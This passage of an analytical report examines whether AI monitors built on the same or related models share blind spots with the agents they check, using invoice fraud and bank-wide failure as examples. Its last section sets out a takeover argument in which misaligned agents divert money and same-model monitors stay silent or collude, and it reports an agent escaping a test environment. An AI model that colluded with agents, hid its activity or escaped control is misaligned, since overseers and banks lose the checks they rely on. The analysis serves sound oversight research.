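This section covers two questions. The first is whether related models make the same mistakes. For example, an agent might overlook changed bank details on an invoice, and another model from the same developer might overlook them too when it reads the same page. The second is whether a model is a poor reviewer of work by related models. For example, the agent might attach a note explaining why it approved the invoice, and a monitor running on a related model might accept the note because it would have produced much the same explanation. Most experiments address only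 one of the two, and they use exam questions, short texts or computer code instead of invoices.

### How often two models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models using a résumé-screening task and two leaderboards (public rankings of models by test score). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models' errors were more correlated when they shared a developer or an architecture (internal design). But larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their developers and architectures differed.

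The 60% figure measures how often models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so the manufacturer can't use it to estimate how many forged invoices would escape detection. An invoice check has only two outcomes, pass or flag, so two monitors that miss the same forgery always give the same wrong answer. The figure matters more for work like estimating bad debts, where two models that arrive at the same wrong number appear to confirm each other.

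Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that takes in both how often models err together and whether they give the same wrong answer. They started from an older one called error consistency. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% of questions without sharing anything. Error consistency removes this chance agreement:

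k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The measure k is 0 if the models match no more often than chance predicts, and 1 if they are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. When two checkers have equal miss rates and are tested on the same planted frauds, k equals the miss correlation ρ.

Error consistency counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they give different answers, and it ignores how confident each model was. Goel and colleagues' replacement, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), uses the probability that each model gives to each answer. For one question, you multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products, which gives the chance that they pick the same option. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. If every question has m options, the chance agreement is:

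p₁·p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer. Dividing by m − 1 assumes that unrelated models would spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. CAPA then puts observed and chance agreement into the same fraction as before. For example, if two models each give the correct answer an average probability of 90% on four-option questions, their chance agreement is about 0.813. If their observed agreement is 0.88, CAPA is (0.88 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.36.

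Goel and colleagues used CAPA and found that leading models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result, but both papers are from 2025 and cover models that are now several generations old.

Newer models still fail on the same tasks. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten coding agents from four developers, running on models that included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each agent worked through 280 chains of 20 programming requests. Each request built on the code left by the previous one, and hidden tests checked whether the code worked. All ten agents failed 16% of the chains, or about 45, on the first attempt. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

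Choosing a different developer among those four would not have made any of the 45 chains succeed on a first attempt. Some of the overlap probably comes from hard requests, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, and some may come from unclear instructions. A language model wrote the requests, and in preliminary trials two strong models never solved about one in five of them. But the original programmers' code passed every test, so the requests were at least possible to fulfill.

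### Where the two votes came from

The earlier invoice calculations used a correlation of 0.44, derived from a rounded version of Kohli's result. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391. With that value, four checks that each miss 10% would let through about 416 of the 10,000 forged invoices instead of 460, so the correction changes little.

Kohli gave the nine models 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. Each model was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, and fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. The models' majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

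Hard questions could explain this, so Kohli sorted the pairs by how much the human annotators had disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way accounted for only about 7% of the panel's shortfall compared with independent judges, or 14% with a finer sorting. The true share could be larger, because language models may not find the same pairs hard as people do. But on the 51 pairs that every model got wrong, about half of the wrong answers were "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of all the pairs. That looks more like a shared bias toward one answer than the effect of unusually difficult sentences.

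Only two of the 36 pairings in Kohli's panel shared a developer: OpenAI's GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini, and Meta's two Llama 4 models. The average correlation of 0.391 therefore almost entirely reflects overlap between models from different developers. Even if both same-developer pairings had the panel's highest correlation, 0.603, the other 34 would still average about 0.38. A company that switched developers to avoid shared mistakes would probably still have many of them.

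Spiro (2026) reports a much higher figure in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Spiro asked the models for the probability of a "yes" outcome on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known, and all three overestimated how often the answer would be yes. Removing questions that the models had probably seen answered in training data barely changed the correlation.

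This number shouldn't be used in the invoice formula. Spiro defined a model's error as its predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two models that answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, because only the outcomes would vary. The shared tendency to expect a yes is better evidence of a common bias. Spiro suggests that overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures could contribute to it.

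### A different model or a different developer

Switching to another developer also means switching models, so an experiment has to separate the effects of the two changes. Otherwise, a company might pay for a second vendor when another model from the first would have worked as well.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to judge which of two answers was better. Together, their verdicts carried as much information as 3.51 independent ones. Two judges built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models differed only in the random choices made during training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models.

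Two systems with the same base model and training method shared far fewer errors than Ghanem and Al-Bander assume for a monitor from the agent's own developer, and not many more than two different models did. On one dataset, being from the same family was associated with a correlation 0.19 higher, but the paper concludes that family alone doesn't explain the shared errors. Choosing the better of two answers is partly a matter of taste, so random variation in training may matter more for that task than for spotting changed bank details.

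*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* found a correlation of about 0.92 between the failures of two copies of one model. Replacing the second copy with a different model weakened the correlation in all six comparisons. Choosing a model from another vendor instead of the same one made no further detectable difference. The researchers had registered a prediction before the experiment that changing vendors would make a difference, and they reported that the prediction failed.

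The null result could have hidden a modest effect of changing vendor, because a bad handoff from the first agent can mislead any model. Kim and colleagues did find, across far more models, that sharing a developer raises the correlation. Still, the experiment that varied the model and the vendor separately found a benefit only from changing the model. The manufacturer might therefore get much of what it wants by running its monitor on another model from its current developer.

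### Reviewing a relative's work

Goel and colleagues also used nine models to judge other models' answers to exam questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because models that resemble a good judge also tend to be accurate. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was lower, but still between 0.35 and 0.65 for all nine judges.

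In one example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The bias also favored similar models from other developers. A judge would show this bias if it marked each answer by comparing it with the one it would have given. It would then mark a shared mistake as correct, and a model from another developer that makes the same mistakes would be just as lenient.

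Cuadron and Gupta ran the most direct test on current models. For each of ten models, they paired 109 wrong solutions to programming requests with correct solutions that the same model had produced for the same requests. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 solutions without knowing which model wrote them. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests.

The three OpenAI models were far more lenient with their own code. Each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong solutions, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong solutions. Each also rejected only 14% to 34% of its own correct solutions, compared with 45% to 61% of other models' correct ones. They approved more of their own code whether or not it was correct, but they judged it no less accurately than other models' code, since they could barely tell right from wrong in either.

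Claude Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer of the ten, but it still accepted 91% of its own wrong solutions and 75% of other models'. At those rates, it would stop about 90 of 1,000 wrong solutions from an agent running on Opus 5.5, and about 250 from an agent running on another model. Two other models showed smaller gaps between their own solutions and others', of 4 and 5 points, and the remaining four showed no clear difference.

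Opus 5.5 was also the best programmer in the group, so its mistakes may have been unusually hard for any reviewer to find. That can't explain the OpenAI results, because those models favored their own correct solutions as well. Nor could the author's name have influenced the reviews, because the reviewers didn't know who had written the code. A more likely cause is that a model that misunderstands a request when writing code will misunderstand it the same way when reviewing, and will reject code that follows a different reading.

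This experiment tested models reviewing their own work, which is a narrower case than reviewing work by another model from the same developer. The averages for other authors combine models from the reviewer's developer with models from other developers. For example, two of the nine other authors for GPT-6 Astra were also OpenAI models, so the averages don't show whether it would review their work more leniently than a Claude model's.

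A deterministic check did help. When Cuadron and Gupta told the agents that a hidden test had failed and gave them one chance to fix the code, the average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%.

Masoero (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested a reviewer from the same developer as the model behind the agent it reviewed. The agent answered support questions about an Amazon data-analysis service. Three models from other developers compared 1,121 factual claims in its answers with human engineers' replies, and Masoero counted the majority verdict. The same-developer reviewer judged the same claims separately.

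| | Majority of three outside judges | Judge from the agent's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims judged correct | 245 | 279 |
| Claims judged incorrect | 57 | 164 |
| Claims it could not check against the human reply | 813 | 678 |
| Improved answers preferred to the agent's earlier ones, out of 35 | 25 | 30 |

The judge from the agent's developer showed no consistent favoritism towards the agent. It found nearly three times as many errors as the panel did. When Masoero asked whether the agent's answer or the engineer's was more useful, this judge chose the agent's in 106 of 192 cases (a figure calculated from the published overlaps), while the panel chose it in 150.

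Results from one judge aren't conclusive, though. The panel needs two of its three judges to call a claim wrong, so it will tend to find fewer errors than a single strict judge, whoever developed that judge. The 164 claims may also include false alarms. When a person rechecked a sample of the panel's correctness verdicts, agreement was only fair. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a same-developer monitor will always be lenient.

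### One hundred and fifty planted errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews by the model that wrote the work with reviews by other developers' models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean, a mix of short programs, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each piece, 150 in total. The reviewers were Claude Opus 4.6 in a fresh session, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two of Google's Gemini models.

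In the main comparison, one Claude review found 56 of the errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two Claude reviews together found 64, or 42.7%. After one Claude review, a second Claude review therefore found 8 more errors, while a GPT-5.4 review found 29 more.

This could be because the two models have different blind spots, or because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer. Claude's three reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, while GPT-5.4 found 64, so a second Claude review would be expected to add less than a GPT-5.4 review. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, on the 145 errors for which both sets were complete. The mixed pair found 82 and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a gap small enough to be chance, so a company could have got most of the benefit by using GPT-5.4 twice.

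The overlap in missed errors is some evidence that using models from different developers also mattered. Song's counts imply a correlation of about 0.31 between the misses of the Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews. The two weaker Claude reviews found 45 errors between them, which implies a correlation of about 0.54. Both figures are imprecise because each comes from one pair of reviews of the same 150 errors.

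The benefit also depended on the outside model and the material it reviewed. Song scored reviewers higher for finding planted errors and lower for reporting anything else. The cheapest Gemini model scored 24.0, below the 28.6 of a fresh Claude session, so switching to a weaker model from another developer didn't help. Claude scored higher than every outside reviewer on computer code but lower than all of them on the tutorials. Invoices and contracts are more like tutorials than code, but Song didn't test whether the difference between the code and tutorial results could be due to chance.

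The scoring may explain some of the mixed pair's advantage. Song's software matched findings to errors partly by comparing keywords with descriptions in Korean, and in the main run 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, while the other reviewers mostly wrote in Korean. The software could therefore have failed to count some of the errors Claude found. It could also count an error as found when a reviewer named the right line but described the wrong problem, and nobody checked its matches by hand. Claude is also not a typical forger, and it was looking for errors that it had planted itself.

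### What this means for fraud and audit

None of these studies put an agent and its monitor to work on payments or audit files and counted the frauds that both missed.

The closest evidence on security monitoring comes from older kinds of statistical model, not language models. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* describes a study by McDonnell and colleagues in which three automated agents built on such models, two of them with quite different methods, sorted records of network intrusions and hospital readmissions. The agents still made joint errors about 3.5 times as often as independence would predict, with a correlation of 0.61, and 57% of errors occurred when the agents agreed. Replacing a language model with a conventional one may therefore help less than a buyer hopes if both have learned from the same past cases.

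The tests on code and sentences could overstate or understate how often models from the same developer miss the same fraud. Invoices are more repetitive than programming requests, and most forgeries may be easy for any decent model to catch, which would leave fewer shared misses. But a correlation measured on accidental mistakes could be far too low for deliberate attacks.

Fraud is also rare, but several of these experiments used equal numbers of right and wrong cases or models that erred a third of the time. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* found that common measures of shared failure, including this type of correlation, can rank two pairs of agents in the wrong order if the agents fail at different rates. A correlation of 0.39 between models that get a third of sentence pairs wrong might not hold for monitors that miss 10% of forged invoices.

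### How much a change of developer buys

With that warning, the manufacturer can use the correlations to estimate roughly how many forgeries its monitor would catch after its agent had approved them. The table shows the number caught per 1,000 approved forgeries, assuming that the agent and monitor each miss 10% of all forged invoices.

| Checkers in the experiment | Correlation | Forgeries caught out of the agent's 1,000 misses |
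|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model, with one passing work to the other | 0.92 | 70 |
| Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.54 | 410 |
| Two Qwen judges that differ only in random training choices | 0.36 to 0.39 | 550 to 580 |
| Nine judges, with nearly all pairings from different developers | 0.39 | 550 |
| One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review | 0.31 | 620 |
| Different models among ten judges | 0.24 | 680 |
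| Checkers with no link between their misses | 0 | 900 |

Comparisons within one experiment are safer than comparisons between experiments, because the tasks differ so much. In Song's test, replacing two Claude reviews with a mixed pair would add about 210 catches per 1,000. Replacing the Qwen twins with two different models would add between 110 and 140. A reasonable guess is that changing the monitor's model would catch one or two more of every ten frauds that the agent missed, provided the new monitor is as accurate as the old one.

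That is a real gain, but it leaves a lot of overlap. With correlations between 0.24 and 0.39, the new monitor would still miss 320 to 450 of the 1,000 faults the agent missed, compared with 100 for an unrelated check. The evidence mostly supports changing the model. Kim and colleagues' survey and one dataset in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* suggest that changing the developer as well helps further, but the only experiment to isolate the developer's effect could not detect one.

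These results also make a beta factor of 0.90 look high for ordinary mistakes. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.89, and only the two agents that handed work to each other came close to that. Even repeated Claude reviews had a correlation of only 0.54, below the 0.61 at which the strong same-developer monitor in the earlier example loses its advantage over a weak one from another developer. But Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code, compared with 75% of wrong code from other sources, which is a good reason not to run a monitor on exactly the same model as the agent.

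### An experiment that would measure it

Ghanem argues that a company has to measure independence between the two systems it actually uses. Song recommends an experiment that varies the author, the reviewer and the context separately. This would be straightforward to do with invoices, though not cheap.

A test could use two models from each of three developers, with all six as close in accuracy as possible. Each model would act as the procurement agent on the same set of genuine and forged invoices. Each would then review the invoices that every agent approved, in a fresh session with the same instructions and documents. This would give 36 pairings of agent and monitor. A model would review its own approvals in 6 of them, those of the other model from its developer in 6, and those of another developer's model in 24.

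Comparing self-review with review by the developer's other model would show how much changing the model helps, and comparing that second model with models from other developers would show how much more changing the developer helps. The genuine invoices make it possible to count false alarms. Repeating the reviews would separate random errors from faults that a model misses every time.

To distinguish a monitor that catches 45% of the agent's misses from one that catches 55%, the experiment needs about 390 missed forgeries per monitor by conventional statistical standards. If the agent misses 10% of forgeries, the experimenters have to plant around 3,900. Fraud investigators should write the forgeries, basing them on real cases, so that no model is tested on forgeries it wrote. Forgeries written to fool one particular model family should go in a separate batch, because an average over both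 kinds wouldn't describe the results for either.

Only half of the reviews should include the agent's note explaining its approval. If a monitor from the same developer misses the forgery with and without the note, the two models probably share a blind spot, and the manufacturer needs to use a different model or call the supplier. If the monitor catches the forgery only without the note, the manufacturer can keep the monitor and withhold the note.

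## What one shared failure would do to many institutions at once

Companies other than the manufacturer could buy the same invoice monitor, and banks other than its own could buy the FIS agent. An ordinary mistake by the model's developer could therefore expose many organizations at once.

### A thousand banks with a 1% risk each

Suppose that 1,000 banks each have an AI monitor, and that each monitor has a 1% chance per year of failing for a month, during which it catches no fraud. (These figures are invented.) If the monitors fail independently, about 10 banks are affected in an average year, and between 4 and 16 in roughly 96% of years. Because each failure lasts only a month, on average fewer than one bank is without a working monitor at any given time.

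Now suppose that all the monitors run on one model and stop detecting fraud only when that model fails. In 99 years out of 100, no bank is affected. In the other year, all 1,000 banks lose detection at once. The average is still 10 banks a year.

| How the monitors fail | Average number of banks affected per year | Most years | Chance per year that more than 300 fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | 4 to 16 banks | Practically zero |
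| With one of three developers, each serving a third of the banks | 10 | None | About 3% |
| With one developer that serves every bank | 10 | None | 1% |

Spreading the banks over three developers makes a large failure three times as likely but a third of the size. Each bank can still use a single supplier, as long as the banks don't all use the same one. The real benefit would be smaller than in the table, because models from different developers miss many of the same cases.

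Suppose a month of blind fraud detection costs a bank $1 million in extra fraud, and each bank has a 1% chance of such a month each year. An insurer that charges 1,000 banks $15,000 each a year collects $15 million and pays an average of $10 million in claims. If the failures are independent, claims exceed premiums in about one year in 20, so a modest reserve is enough. If detection fails at all the banks together, the insurer owes $1 billion, or about 67 years of premiums. Such a failure has a nearly even chance of happening before the insurer has saved that much.

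A shared failure would also leave too few outside investigators to help. Investigators who can review 20 banks' payments a month could handle 10 scattered failures a year, but would need more than four years to work through 1,000 banks that failed at once. Regulators would also have more trouble noticing the problem, because they often find problems by spotting one bank whose figures differ from the others'. If fraud alerts fell at every bank at once, regulators might think there was less fraud.

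The equal averages also understate the losses from a shared model. With independent failures, a criminal would have to find the one bank in a thousand that misses forged invoices. When every bank misses them, a criminal can target any bank, and those who notice will send more forged invoices while the failure lasts. The loss per bank would then be more than $1 million.

### An update that makes the monitor worse

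A developer might release a new version of a model that is better at most tasks but worse at spotting altered bank details. A fraud monitor using the new version would keep running, and its reports would show the same level of confidence as before.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, says in the June 2026 draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that banks may get little notice of such a change, and that going back to the old version can be difficult or even impossible.

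Developers' own tests can miss a change that makes a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, excessively agreeable. The company's tests had looked good, but users soon complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. People notice when a chatbot flatters them, but few customers would complain if an invoice monitor became a little too agreeable and approved more invoices.

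Each bank would also have trouble seeing the problem in its own figures. Suppose a bank normally learns of 10 frauds a month that its monitor missed, and the update raises this to 13. The number varies by about 3 from month to month by chance, so the bank could easily dismiss the rise. Across 1,000 banks, the total would go from 10,000 to 13,000, while chance would typically move it by only about 100.

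Members of the AI Consortium similarly said in June 2026 that a supplier's outage could spread problems within minutes, while correlated errors might spread slowly and go unnoticed until somebody compares firms. They suggested more standardized reporting of AI incidents. But pooled reports of missed fraud would still arrive late, because companies often discover fraud months after paying.

### CrowdStrike, and monitors that stop working

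An outage is much easier to notice than fraud that a shared model misses. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which monitors computers for signs of attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks.

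The fault was small. The new file made Falcon try to read a 21st value from a list that held only 20. CrowdStrike used a program to validate updates before release, but a bug in that program let the file pass.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected machines that hadn't yet received it. But many machines that had already crashed couldn't stay running long enough to download a repair, so staff had to restart them one by one in a special mode and delete the faulty file. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were working again after six days and about 99% after ten. Parametrix, a company that models outages for insurers, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion at Fortune 500 companies, not counting Microsoft.

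The CrowdStrike outage is a good precedent for how fast and how far a failure in shared security software can spread. It is a poor precedent for a monitor that silently misses fraud, because everyone could see the crashed screens and engineers knew the cause within hours. It also involved no language model. CrowdStrike later started releasing such updates in stages, which would help with AI monitors too. If a developer tried a new version on 10 of the 1,000 banks first, an obvious fault would reach only those 10, but a silent one might pass the trial and reach the other 990.

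When a monitor stops working, a bank has to choose between holding payments and releasing them unchecked. The FSB's draft recommends that firms plan for this where the AI does important work, by lining up another supplier or keeping the ability to do the job manually.

Banks may not be able to fall back on manual work for long. If Amalgamated Bank cut its investigators in line with the 98% time saving it projects, the remaining staff could handle about 1 case in 50 by hand. Switching to another supplier may not work either if every bank has chosen the same backup, because that supplier would have to absorb all the extra demand on the same day.

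Citing recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, the Bank of England said financial institutions needed to avoid relying on a single provider of critical software (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, Reuters, November 2026). A bank with monitors from two developers could still lose both in one outage if they run in the same cloud.

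A developer can also withdraw a working model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after complaints. Bank analysts who pasted cases into ChatGPT would have found their model changed overnight, while a monitor that used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API would have kept working because businesses never lost access there.

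A safety incident could lead to a more abrupt withdrawal. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (October 2026) reports that in July an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If a developer or a government suspended a model after an incident like that, banks that used it to triage fraud alerts would lose that monitoring, even though the incident happened elsewhere. Even if the suspension were justified, someone would still have to check the payments.

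### A fraud that works on every customer

The third possible cause is a fraud technique that gets past one model and therefore past many of the monitors built on it. Unlike a bad update, this may involve no change to the model, since the weakness could have been there from the start.

A few banks would probably lose money first, then more as the technique spread among criminals. Banks with a different kind of monitoring would report the attempts they had blocked, which would give the others an early warning. There would be no such warning if every bank used the affected model.

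Fixed rules would limit the damage, provided they cover the new fraud. But banks have started using AI to write these rules too. The FSB's draft describes a large international bank whose AI agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to block them. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped reduce fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year compared with the same period in 2025.

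The bank's fraud team approves each rule before it runs, and the rule is deterministic from then on. The team can reject a bad proposal, but it can't approve a rule that the agent never proposed. If many banks used the same model to propose rules, their rulebooks could have the same gaps. This bank built its system in-house on its own data, so its rules may well differ from its competitors'.

### Simulated traders with the same bad information

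*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* tests what happens when many AI agents act on the same mistake, though it looks at financial markets rather than monitoring. This is hard to study in real banks.

In the first experiment, seven language models each responded to 64 trading scenarios, five times per scenario. The researchers removed the part of each response that the gap between the asset's price and its true value could explain, then measured how far the remaining parts moved together. If ρ is the average correlation between N agents and σ² is the variance of one agent's remaining behavior, the variance of the group's average is:

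(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second, just as adding checkers can't reduce misses that have a common cause. For these models, one agent's variance was 0.021, and averaging any number of agents could not bring the variance below 0.010. The correlation was more closely related to capability than to provider, but seven models give only 21 pairs, too few to rule out a modest provider effect.

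The researchers then simulated a market in one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Some traders were language models, and the rest bought and sold at random. Each simulation used only one of three models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small Gemini model. As the share of AI traders rose, the price followed the true value more closely. The AI traders' similarity did no harm here because they had good information.

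In another version, every AI trader received eight comments per round claiming that its estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were AI, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured how readily the models follow bad instructions. The researchers ran each condition only three times and never mixed models in one market. But the same comments misled models from two companies, so mixing might not have helped much. For fraud monitors, the equivalent would be a false notice that a supplier had changed its account details, sent to every bank, whichever model each one used.

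Evidence from real banks is weaker. Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, claims that the US banking system is becoming "algorithmically coupled". He studies 809 financial institutions and counts one as an AI adopter if its regulatory filings mention generative AI. He finds that a bank's profits tend to rise with AI adoption by similar banks. This doesn't show that the banks' monitors would fail at the same time, because banks could all profit from AI without using the same model, let alone having the same blind spot.

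### What insurers will cover

Insurers already worry about AI losses that occur at the same time. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies since January 2026.

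An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. The $1 billion claim from the thousand banks poses the same problem.

These exclusions mostly concern liability to other people. A bank or manufacturer that paid a forged invoice would be more likely to claim under a crime or cyber policy, whose terms may differ. An insurer can also keep the cover but cap its total payout for any one event. With a cap of $100 million, each of the 1,000 banks would recover a tenth of its $1 million loss. After the CrowdStrike outage, Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of its estimate of Fortune 500 losses, partly because many companies had low policy limits or large deductibles.

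### What financial authorities have said

Financial authorities have warned about shared models since at least 2025. In *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (April 2025), the Bank of England warned that weaknesses shared by widely used models could cause many firms to misestimate certain risks. That October, members of the AI Consortium said that similar models could cause correlated errors even when firms buy them from different vendors.

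The same month, the Financial Stability Board (2025) published a case study of the AI supply chain that considered how critical the main suppliers are, how concentrated the market is and how easily firms could replace a supplier. The board also admitted that authorities know little about how much firms depend on the same suppliers. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reported that the FSB described authorities' monitoring as at an "early stage" and found dependence on outside suppliers particularly difficult to track.

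By 2026, much of the concern had shifted to cyberattacks. In an August letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, FSB chair Andrew Bailey asked financial institutions to make sure that they could recover from an incident and that their critical suppliers were resilient (Financial Stability Board, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes his warning that AI-driven cyber risk could undermine confidence in the whole financial system, especially because outside services are so concentrated among a few suppliers.

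These warnings, including the example of a thousand banks with one monitor, are mostly about what could happen. According to Reuters (Bruce, 2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in April 2026 that firms had not yet deployed advanced AI, such as agents, in ways that pose systemic risk, but warned that this could change quickly.

The UK can designate an outside supplier as critical to the financial system, which brings it under direct oversight. Treasury minister Lucy Rigby told a parliamentary committee that the government expected to make its first designations in 2026, but she wouldn't name the companies being considered. Oversight of a model developer could make outages less likely and recovery faster, but it wouldn't by itself show regulators how many banks would miss the same forged invoice.

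## What it would mean if the shared model worked against its users

Bad updates, outages and new fraud techniques can disable a bank's monitoring even if the model isn't hostile to the bank. Some AI safety researchers also worry about misaligned models, which pursue aims their users don't share. If a misaligned model ran the manufacturer's procurement agent, the agent might send company money to an account it controlled. A monitor running on the same model might see the payment and not report it.

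### The argument in six steps

Applied to banks, security teams and auditors, the argument runs as follows:

1. One developer's model runs agents at many organizations, where they can make payments, grant access and edit records.
2. The model is misaligned, and so are nearly all its copies, because they are the same software with the same training.
3. The agents use their access for their own ends, for example by moving money to outside accounts.
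4. A bank, a security team or an auditor would normally notice an unexplained payment, login or record.
5. The monitors that should notice run on the same model, and they raise no alert.
6. By the time people find out, the agents have too much money, computing power or control for anyone to take it back.

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky, supplies much of this. Karnofsky argues that AI systems could overpower humanity without being smarter than people, because there could be so many of them. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for:

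10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

That is enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year each, a number equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky suggests the copies could send money to outside bank accounts and recruit people to rent servers for them. They could also use what he calls "fakery" to make a company's servers appear to be doing useful work while the AI systems used them for something else.

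The essay assumes that AI systems have hostile aims and coordinate with each other, so it can't show how likely either is. Karnofsky relies on the same assumption when he answers the objection that AI systems belonging to rival companies and governments would keep each other in check. He replies that this balance of power doesn't help if the systems are willing to cooperate against people. But the manufacturer needs to know whether a bank's monitor would cooperate with a customer's agent.

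In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano worries that training could produce systems that seek influence and behave well because good behavior earns them more of it. He calls attempts to suppress such systems "immune systems". If AI becomes more sophisticated than people, the immune systems will have to be automated, and these automated monitors could start seeking influence too. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems.

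His argument applies even without a shared model, because similar training at two developers could produce models with similar aims. Using a monitor from another developer would therefore not remove his worry, but it would remove the simplest reason for the agent and the monitor to have the same aims, which is that they are the same model.

Christiano also describes a "correlated automation failure", which would probably happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems fail and create conditions that other systems were not trained for, so those fail too. This could start without any system having hostile aims. But he argues that once society could no longer recover from such a failure, influence-seeking systems would have less reason to keep behaving well. He also describes a quieter version, in which leaders discover that their institutions no longer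 follow orders.

Dung and Mai (2025) warn that correlated failures could also weaken the combinations of techniques that developers use to keep AI systems from causing harm.

### Three reasons a monitor might raise no alert

A monitor might share the agent's blind spot and fail to detect an improper payment. It might share the agent's aims and detect the payment but let it through. Or it might actively help the agent, for example by persuading an employee to ignore a warning from another system. Each of these problems needs different evidence, though people often treat them as one.

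Researchers can show a shared blind spot by planting faults and counting how often both models miss them. The error correlations between language models are this kind of evidence, and they support only the blind-spot explanation.

Those correlations may not apply to deliberate theft. They predict that a monitor will do worse than usual on invoices that also fooled the agent. An agent that knowingly pays itself hasn't been fooled, so a monitor with no hostile aims might catch such payments at its usual rate.

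A monitor that identifies a wrong payment when asked about it directly, but doesn't flag it in its normal work, would be evidence of shared aims. It should fail to flag such payments more often when the agent that made them runs on the same model. Even then, two systems with the same kind of aim won't necessarily cooperate. If the agent aims for a high score for processing invoices and the monitor aims for a high score for finding fraud, the monitor does best by catching the agent.

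Evidence that the monitor actively helps the agent would have to include an action, such as warning the agent or altering a record, and not just missed alerts.

The distinction affects how much extra monitors are worth. Imagine that a misaligned agent makes 10,000 improper payments and that four monitors each miss 10% of them independently. One payment escapes. Now imagine that the monitors also recognize but deliberately let through the same fraction *h* of the payments. The proportion that escapes is:

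h + (1 − h) × 0.1⁴

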